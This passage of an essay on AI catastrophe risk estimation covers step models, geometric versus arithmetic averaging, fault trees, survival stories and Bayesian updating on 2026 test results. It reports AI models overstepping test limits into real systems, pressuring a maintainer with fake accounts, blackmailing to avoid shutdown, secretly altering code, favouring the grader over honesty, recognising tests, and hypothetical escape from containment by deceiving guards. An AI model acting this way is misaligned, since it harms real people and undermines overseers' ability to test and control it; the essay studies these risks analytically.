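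The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step. Half of the results are then below 1%, and only about one in twenty are above 27%. But three of the twelve reviewers gave totals of 30% or more. This is probably partly because the model draws the probability of each step separately, whereas someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others. Kokotajlo, for example, gave at least 75% for each of the six steps.

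In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied the same idea to a larger group of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey asked respondents to assume AGI would be invented, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

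Bates then randomly picked one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%, while the simple average was perhaps 15%.

The method comes from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations when standard estimates imply many. Bates explains it with an example from Scott Alexander. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average is five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising, because the coin lands tails half the time.

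Bates concludes that the real risk from AI is almost ten times lower than most experts think. This doesn't follow, because the Fermi paradox poses a different problem. It concerns how likely it is that the number of civilisations is zero, and the average number is a poor guide to that. For AI, people want to know the chance of a catastrophe. If a coin toss had decided whether AI was certain to destroy humanity or certain not to, that chance would be 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. If the 5,000 results are equally likely levels of risk, the overall risk is their simple average, about 15%.

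The simulated worlds are also combinations of people's opinions, so "half of worlds are safe" means only that half of the combinations gave a low risk of catastrophe. Bates acknowledges that the method is very fragile if answers to different steps are correlated, and that it relies on survey respondents being right on average.

The spread is still useful for deciding what to investigate. If the true risk is probably either very low or very high, evidence about which it is could be more useful than a better estimate of the average. Bates found that one of the most informative questions was whether a misbehaving AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity, which is Carlsmith's step 5. The self-described experts also differed from the whole group mainly on this step, with an average estimate of 76% compared with the group's 57%.

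### Which average answers which question

Bates's 1.6% and 15% are two averages of the same results. Freitas-Groff's base rates raised the same problem. A simpler case is two equally credible people who put the risk at 20% and 0.2%:

arithmetic mean = (20% + 0.2%) / 2 = 10.1%

geometric mean = √(0.2 × 0.002) = 0.02 = 2%.

Most people who favour the geometric mean apply it to the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here that gives 2.2%.

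The arithmetic mean is the right answer if one of the two people is correct and you have no idea which. Of 1,000 such situations, 500 would have a risk of 20%, so about 100 of those would end in catastrophe. The other 500 would have a risk of 0.2%, so about one would. The total is 101 in 1,000, or 10.1%. This is the number to use when calculating expected harm, for example to decide how much to spend on prevention.

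The geometric mean suits a different case, where both people are making imperfect estimates of the same risk and are as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. If one estimate is 100 times the other, a sensible compromise is then ten times the lower one. In two large comparisons on questions whose answers later became known, the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. But probably few of those questions resembled human extinction, where it is very hard to tell from experience whether the probability is 0.2% or 0.00002%.

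Another theoretical argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that, unlike the arithmetic mean, it gives the same answer whether you average the estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose both people learn something that is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The 20% estimate becomes 50% and the 0.2% estimate becomes 0.8%, and the arithmetic mean of the new estimates is 25%. But if you average the original estimates first, you get 10.1%, which the evidence raises to 31%. *Support for geometric pooling* cites a related result that, except in trivial cases, a weighted arithmetic average can't match what a Bayesian would conclude by treating the experts' opinions as evidence.

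People who prefer the arithmetic mean can answer the point about order. If only one of the two people is right, the new evidence should also increase your trust in the first person, who expected it more than the second did. Shifting the weights to about 61% and 39% gives 31% in both cases, so the problem comes from keeping the weights equal.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you know nothing about the subject or about which expert to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%. In an online discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, one participant thought the geometric mean was a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with several exceptions. Another asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds had any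 meaning that would justify using it as a probability, and it is hard to see one for Bates's simulated worlds.

A single tiny estimate can also sharply lower the geometric mean. If the more optimistic person changes their estimate from 0.2% to 0.0002%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 10%, but the geometric mean falls from 2% to 0.06%. One answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so Bates had to change every 0% to 1%.

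The overall estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers have an arithmetic mean of about 17%, a median of just under 3% and a geometric mean of about 1%. Leaving out the two lowest estimates raises the geometric mean to about 6%. Choosing one of these figures to represent the reviewers' view therefore involves deciding how much weight to give a very confident sceptic.

### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

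Critics object that this kind of model produces low numbers whatever the truth is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could have affected his own estimate.

People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, their product is 74%, but someone who cautiously assigns 80% to each will get 26%. Splitting the same story into twelve steps at 80% each would give 7%.

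Fully imagining that the earlier steps have happened is also hard. By step 5, AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage despite the warnings, so governments and companies are probably less competent, or the technical problem harder, than most people would assume today. A reviewer who answers step 5 while picturing today's world will give too low a number. Kokotajlo, who raised this objection, gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six answers multiply to only 44%.

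Finally, a catastrophe can happen without all six steps. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or that a system might seek power without meeting his definition of APS. Participants in a workshop on the interactive model thought the trillion-dollar step fit some routes to catastrophe poorly. An AI that gained control legally, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure, might do little visible damage first.

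Carlsmith therefore regards his product as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the routes it leaves out. Lifland put the risk at 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and at 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Soares and Lifland also object that the steps describe what has to go wrong, when they could describe what has to go right for humanity to survive.

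The evidence that multiplying steps biases estimates downward is suggestive but weak. Carlsmith tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to his original answer. When Bates's respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. For self-described experts, the averages were 39.1% and 29.6%.

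Critics would expect gaps in this direction, but there are other possible causes. The lower figures are products of averages, which come out too low if the same people tend to be pessimistic about every step. The direct question may also have covered routes that the steps left out. The superforecasters' medians have a similar problem, since they multiply to 0.2% while the median for the whole sequence was 1%.

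Carlsmith's main reply is that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Some events do need many things to happen, and a person who guesses the total directly may not notice how many. A single guess also implies judgements about the steps, even if the person hasn't thought about them. Someone who puts the total at 30%, and agrees with Carlsmith's 52% for the first two steps, must believe that the remaining four have a combined probability of 58%, or about 87% each if all four are equal. If that seems too high, either the 30% is wrong or a good part of the risk comes from routes outside the model.

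## Counting the ways to fail or survive

Carlsmith's six steps describe one route to catastrophe, but a fault tree can show many routes in one diagram. Engineers put the failure they want to prevent at the top, its immediate causes below it, then the causes of those causes, and so on. Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

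Imagine a hospital that loses all power only if the mains fail and the backup generator fails too. That is an AND gate. The generator fails if it has no fuel or if it won't start, which is an OR gate. If the causes are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

With a 2% chance of no fuel and a 3% chance of not starting, the generator has a 4.9% chance of failing. If the mains have a 10% chance of failing this year, the chance of losing all power is about 0.5%.

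*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Engineers understand the parts of a reactor well and can list most of the ways it might fail. Fault trees would need major changes to work well for AI, because general-purpose systems can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

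### A tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one much-discussed scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces more and more intelligent successors, a process known as takeoff, until one is superintelligent and powerful enough to take over the world. That AI then causes a global catastrophe. The scenario needs six conditions, all under AND gates:

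1. Self-improving AI can become superintelligent.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

The first three conditions give a superintelligence the power to cause a catastrophe, and the other three lead it to use that power. Preventing any one of the six would prevent this kind of catastrophe.

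In their model, Barrett and Baum assume that a superintelligence with power over the whole world is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who considers humanity's permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe needs only the first three conditions and will usually get a higher probability from the same tree.

Several conditions branch further. Creating a seed AI has an OR gate, because someone could use a new design, copy a human brain in software, or find some other way. Copying a brain has an AND gate, because researchers would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it. A new design could be an AGI, a partial imitation of the brain, or a system that is worse than people at most things but excellent at AI research.

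Containment has two parts, limits on takeoff and restrictions on the superintelligence itself. Takeoff might be too fast for anyone to intervene, or people might fail to stop a slow one. The superintelligence might be unrestricted because its makers never tried to contain it, or it might escape, perhaps by persuading its guards or pretending to malfunction. Barrett and Baum join the two parts with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. An AND gate makes more sense, since there would be no superintelligence to restrict if the limits on takeoff worked. If each part had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would have a 25% chance of failing with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

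For the AI's goals, Barrett and Baum deliberately left two gates undecided and labelled them "AND/OR?". Before takeoff, developers could give the seed AI safe goals, make its goals stable, keep it open to correction, or take some other measure. Any one of these might be enough, or all of them might be necessary, since safe goals are not much use if they later change. If each of the four has an independent 50% chance of failing, this part of the effort has a 6.25% chance of failing if one measure is enough and a 93.75% chance if all four are necessary. Better estimates for each measure would not show which case applies.

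Even without probabilities, the tree helps people see where an intervention would act. Barrett and Baum add several interventions to it. For example, review boards could stop risky projects or insist on containment, and technology that enhanced human abilities might help people keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one. The tree can also help identify early events to watch for.

Some conditions affect one another. A seed AI built early would run on weaker hardware, so its takeoff would probably be slower and easier to contain, but people would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe.

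### Numbers for three of the six conditions

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) puts numbers on conditions 3, 4 and 5, based on a debate between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, whereas Goertzel expects such an AI to reveal its goals while it is still bad at lying. Bostrom thinks it is very hard to give an AI human values, and Goertzel thinks it is only somewhat harder than teaching it other things. Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals from change, while Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, which people might find acceptable.

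| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% |

The weighted averages for the three rows are 51%, 55% and 90.5%, which multiply to about 25%. Bostrom's views alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Baum and colleagues produced all the figures quickly, as an illustration, from their own reading of the two men's arguments. They set the other three conditions to 100%, although they thought the creation of a seed AI was far from guaranteed. They warn that 25% is probably too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

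The model is more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. Baum and colleagues gave little weight to Bostrom's view of deception, partly because the AI of 2017 was nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. That reason is now out of date, but accepting Bostrom's view completely would raise the total only from 25% to 30%. The dispute about teaching an AI human values has a much larger effect, since the total would be 18% if Goertzel is right and 42% if Bostrom is.

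One safety measure can also make one condition less likely and another more likely. Strict confinement, such as cutting an AI off from the internet, should make containment less likely to fail, but it might also give the AI fewer chances to learn what people value. Suppose it lowered the first row's probability from 51% to 30% but raised the second row's from 55% to 90%. The product of the two would fall only from 28% to 27%, so confinement would barely reduce the risk.

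### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) instead ask what could save humanity. They look a few thousand years ahead and describe four possibilities.

In a technical plateau, the science is too difficult for anyone to build AI that could destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because AI can help improve AI. They also think that millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough, even without superintelligence.

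In a cultural plateau, humanity bans AI research. Governments and companies would have to agree that AI is dangerous, give up large rewards and trust their rivals to do the same. A serious accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But deadly accidents don't always lead to bans, since cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year.

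In the alignment scenario, extremely powerful AI exists but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity. The AI doesn't have to share human values, since one that cared only about abstract mathematics might leave people alone. But it might still compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to control it. If it flew off into space, companies would go back to building one they could use.

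Oversight means that people can reliably detect and disable any AI that is trying to destroy them. The main difficulty is keeping this up for thousands of years while AI becomes more powerful. Even if the chance of a fatal lapse were 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one lapse over a thousand years would be 63%.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as successive layers of protection, so humanity is doomed only if all of them fail:

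P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails)
× P(cultural plateau fails, given that the technical plateau failed)
× P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus failed)
× P(oversight fails, given that the other three failed).

Doom here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a world where AI governs but people remain largely free in their personal lives.

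If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has an 80% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 41%. The table gives five imaginary people's estimates of the chance that each layer will work.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
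| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each layer's chance of failing differ by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they report a probability of doom of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

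They conclude that the probability of doom is significant, "at least 5%". Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the probability of doom below 5%, alignment and oversight together must have more than a 75% chance of working, because 20% × 25% = 5%. They think the difficulties facing each layer make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable.

This argument depends on the 80% figure. Someone who is 96% sure of a plateau can keep their estimate of doom below 5% without relying on alignment or oversight. That much confidence is hard to justify for a plateau lasting thousands of years, but it might be easier to defend for a shorter one, especially for someone who expects a ban.

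### When the layers fail together

The formula accounts for layers that tend to fail together only if people estimate each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. It is easy to estimate how often oversight would fail in general, forgetting to assume that humanity has already failed to ban dangerous AI or to align it. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four layers structurally independent, but acknowledge that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee.

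Suppose there is a 10% chance of an all-out race between great powers. The race pours money into research until any technical barrier falls, rules out a ban, and leaves no time for alignment or oversight, so all four layers fail. Suppose also that each layer still fails half the time overall. Without a race, each must then fail with a probability q, where

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.5,

so q is about 44.4%. If the layers are independent when there is no race, then

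P(doom) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444⁴ ≈ 13.5%.

The 13.5% risk is more than twice 6.25%, although no single layer has become less reliable. The race contributes 10 of the 13.5 percentage points. The correct failure probabilities for the four layers, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed, are 50%, 56%, 64% and 75%. They rise because each failure makes it more likely that there is a race. Multiplying them also gives 13.5%.

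A Bayesian network represents this with an arrow from the race to each of the four layers. Every item in the network has a table of its probabilities for each state of the items that influence it. Here, the table for each layer would give a 100% chance of failure with a race and 44.4% without one. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from evidence. If the first two layers have failed, the probability of a race rises from 10% to 36%.

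Layers can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They conclude that advocates of a ban should be ready to use accidents that do happen, not that people should let accidents happen. In a risk estimate, then, better oversight can lower the probability of a cultural plateau.

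Bayesian networks are hard to build. An item with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table of 1,024 rows, and Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for such tables. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show AI speeding up research that improves AI.

Leaving out the connections between uncertain quantities makes a model simpler but not necessarily more reliable. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk assume no such relationships, and that this assumption "is rarely justified". They also found no consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure is best for each kind of AI risk.

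### Survival stories that nobody listed

The philosopher Leonard Dung accepts the method but argues that it tends to overestimate the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that nobody has listed. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs that people can't control and that aren't aligned with human goals. If one tried to take over, the others might stop it. Similarly, no human has destroyed humanity, because no individual is powerful enough and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

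Cappelen and colleagues classed stable conflict between misaligned AIs as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that this doesn't help if people overlook the scenario when they estimate oversight's chances. Adding an "other" category doesn't help much either, because nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. Models like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, for the opposite reason. Dung recommends using both, and takes a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound as a sign that at least one estimate is wrong. For example, Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% by 2070 is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25% for the next few thousand years. These two estimates are inconsistent unless the gap comes from their different definitions of catastrophe.

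These estimates are bounds only if the probabilities behind them are correct. Someone who is too optimistic about alignment can miss several survival stories and still underestimate the probability of doom.

In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept a world of many AIs as a fifth survival story and agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk. If the fifth story had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, it would reduce the estimated risk from 6.25% to 5%. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for not coming, such as illness or a better party. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but they consider this unlikely. The comparison only weakly supports their view, because people know from experience why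 friends miss parties and have no similar experience with superintelligence.

It is also unclear how much safer many AIs would be than one. If each AI has a 30% chance of being aligned, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving a single AI. With many AIs, about 30% would be aligned, and if they all bargained peacefully, humanity might survive with about 30% of the world's resources. But Cappelen and colleagues note that the AIs might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and that aligning an AI might make it weaker.

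Other critics thought particular layers were stronger than Cappelen and colleagues had allowed. Rory Svarc argued that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have them without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, and that people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that anger about rapid automation could bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good case in which labour unrest permanently stopped automation, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that discontented workers in America would have little influence on Chinese policy. Kate Vredenburgh objected that the method may not suit harms that build up gradually.

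### Adding up separate routes

Another approach is to divide catastrophes into separate routes and add up their probabilities. Addition works only if no two routes can happen together; otherwise it counts some futures twice. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19%, not 20%.

A team in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest used this approach to include catastrophes in which people never lose control of AI. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe at 26%. They divided that probability among 16 scenarios, according to whether competition is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one AI or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each scenario, they estimated how likely people were to have lost control of an AGI, and whether humanity could recover.

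The total existential risk came to 11.7%, with 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from everything else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made more likely. If this is right, models that consider only loss of control leave out about half the risk.

The team's starting point of 26% is weak, however. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 38% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%, which the team divided by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get 26%. The division assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe unless AGI arrives by then. The estimate also leaves out any takeover that kills less than a tenth of humanity. The split between the routes depends on more than sixty further judgements, each given as a single number with no range.

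The routes are also hard to separate. A misaligned AI might spread false information that starts a nuclear war, which is both a loss of control and a war. The team counted such cases only as loss of control. Counting them under both headings would have made the total too high.

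## What tests of existing AI systems add

The probabilities in the step-by-step models and fault trees come mostly from people's judgement. Nobody can test the catastrophe itself, but tests of existing AI systems can inform some of those judgements.

### How a test result changes an estimate

A finding about today's systems should raise an estimate of the risk if it is more likely in a world headed for an AI catastrophe than in one that isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives a simple rule for using it:

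odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before testers check whether a leading model will deceive people to complete a task. This person thinks the testers have a 90% chance of finding deception if the world is headed for catastrophe, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because developers might fix the fault later or it might never do serious harm. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so finding deception would change the odds to 1.5 to 9 and raise their estimate to about 14%.

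If they find none, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, and the risk falls to about 2.7%. Finding deception would change the estimate less, however alarming it was, because this person expected it in either kind of world.

Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise an estimated risk of 10% to 27%. But if the same flaw in training caused all three, the second and third add little evidence, as with the tournament's related results on AI progress.

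People who agree about what happened can disagree about the ratio. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were due to a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back. If the misconfiguration explains everything, the incidents were equally likely in both kinds of world, so the ratio is 1 and nobody's estimate should change. If a well-aligned model would have stopped on seeing signs that the systems were real, the ratio is above 1.

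### Capability and misbehaviour in 2026

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could usually complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. A month later, METR (2026) tested the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and the set was too easy to establish the upper limit of its abilities.

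METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above another recent Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but again thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

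Automated AI research matters for risk estimates because it could produce much stronger systems before anyone has properly tested the current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

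Tests of behaviour have produced clearer warnings. In a security challenge, the UK AI Security Institute had Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

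The incidents Anthropic disclosed in the summer were much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000 records. The two rates come from different models, tasks and definitions of an incident, so neither is a general rate of AI misbehavior.

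The first search had also missed some records, including those of a fourth break-in in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such events are uncommon in testing, but the January break-in went unnoticed until August, which raises doubts about how quickly the company would notice another.

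Researchers also build artificial situations to find out what a model might do. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2025 that models would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. In their 2026 simulations, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled records to influence later decisions. Because the researchers choose the situations, the results don't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

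### Developers' own risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that rate the catastrophic risk from its own models. One threat they cover is a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might falsify safety research results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, and the company has since published two fuller reports.

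| Date of report | Main models covered | Rating of this risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on four claims: experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, tests of Opus 4.6 found none, the model could not have undermined those tests, and it had limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to carry out long tasks. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if AI can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what it does, but "highly plausible" if AI routinely does the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

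For August, the company used a more formal argument. It distinguished misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = P(it exists) × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates these terms in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", so readers have to supply their own numbers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, a 10% chance that the fault would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.2% instead of 2% would get 0.01%.

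Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, explains that Anthropic's claims alone would imply a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Many of the claims depend on the first, that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that much of the argument fails if this is wrong.

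Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that the company would notice if it weren't. The company didn't notice that its models had real internet access in 141,000 test runs until events at OpenAI prompted a review. He also objects to treating eight specific pathways to catastrophe as if they covered nearly all the risk. By preparing for those eight, a company learns little about how it would cope with a danger it didn't foresee. Dung applied the same reasoning to survival, arguing that humanity might survive in ways nobody has listed.

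METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

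The review was brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement is therefore one more judgement based largely on evidence the company selected, rather than a second measurement of the risk.

METR had reached a similar verdict about a different section of the February report, on AI that automates research. In its May review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

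Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that checking companies' safety claims is premature because most are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it. Cotra works with METR, so she is partly arguing for her own kind of work, but the redactions in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic illustrate the problem she describes.

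### Models that learn to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, so an ordinary test has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish them.

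Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

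The first copy should keep its promise more often if the model follows the leadership, and the second should if it follows the grader. The researchers could have described the preferences in the task instructions, but a capable model might have disbelieved the description or recognised the test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

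A simpler explanation would be that later versions respond more strongly to any invented document. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also used documents about trivial matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over other authorities. The results changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. The trend varied from test to test.

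In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The study is most relevant to the third step of Carlsmith's argument, the difficulty of building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways. It gives evidence that training can give a model an aim its developers didn't intend, and that good results can hide that aim. It doesn't show that the models seek power, since they gain no power by breaking a promise to finish some code. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case such a model might try to seize control of its own reward, but their main experiments did not test this.

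Carlsmith gave the third step a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. If the result is 1.5 times as likely when the step is true as when it is false, that probability rises to 50%. With the other steps unchanged, his total rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. Someone who already expected training to have this effect should raise their estimate less. The missing safety training is another reason for caution, because companies add such training before they release a model. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training will always solve the problem, since a model that correctly anticipates the grader's preferences gets high scores there too.

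### Extending the results to stronger systems

A model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues found examples of this. When a prompt openly set users' wishes against a grader's, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the users' preferred style. Such good behaviour is weak evidence of how the model would act in situations that don't look like tests.

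In the example with a 10% prior, a clean result lowered the risk to 2.7% because its probability was only 10% in a world headed for catastrophe, compared with 40% in a safe world. If deceptive models often recognise the test, that 10% might instead be 36%. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.9, and a clean result would lower the risk only to about 9.1%.

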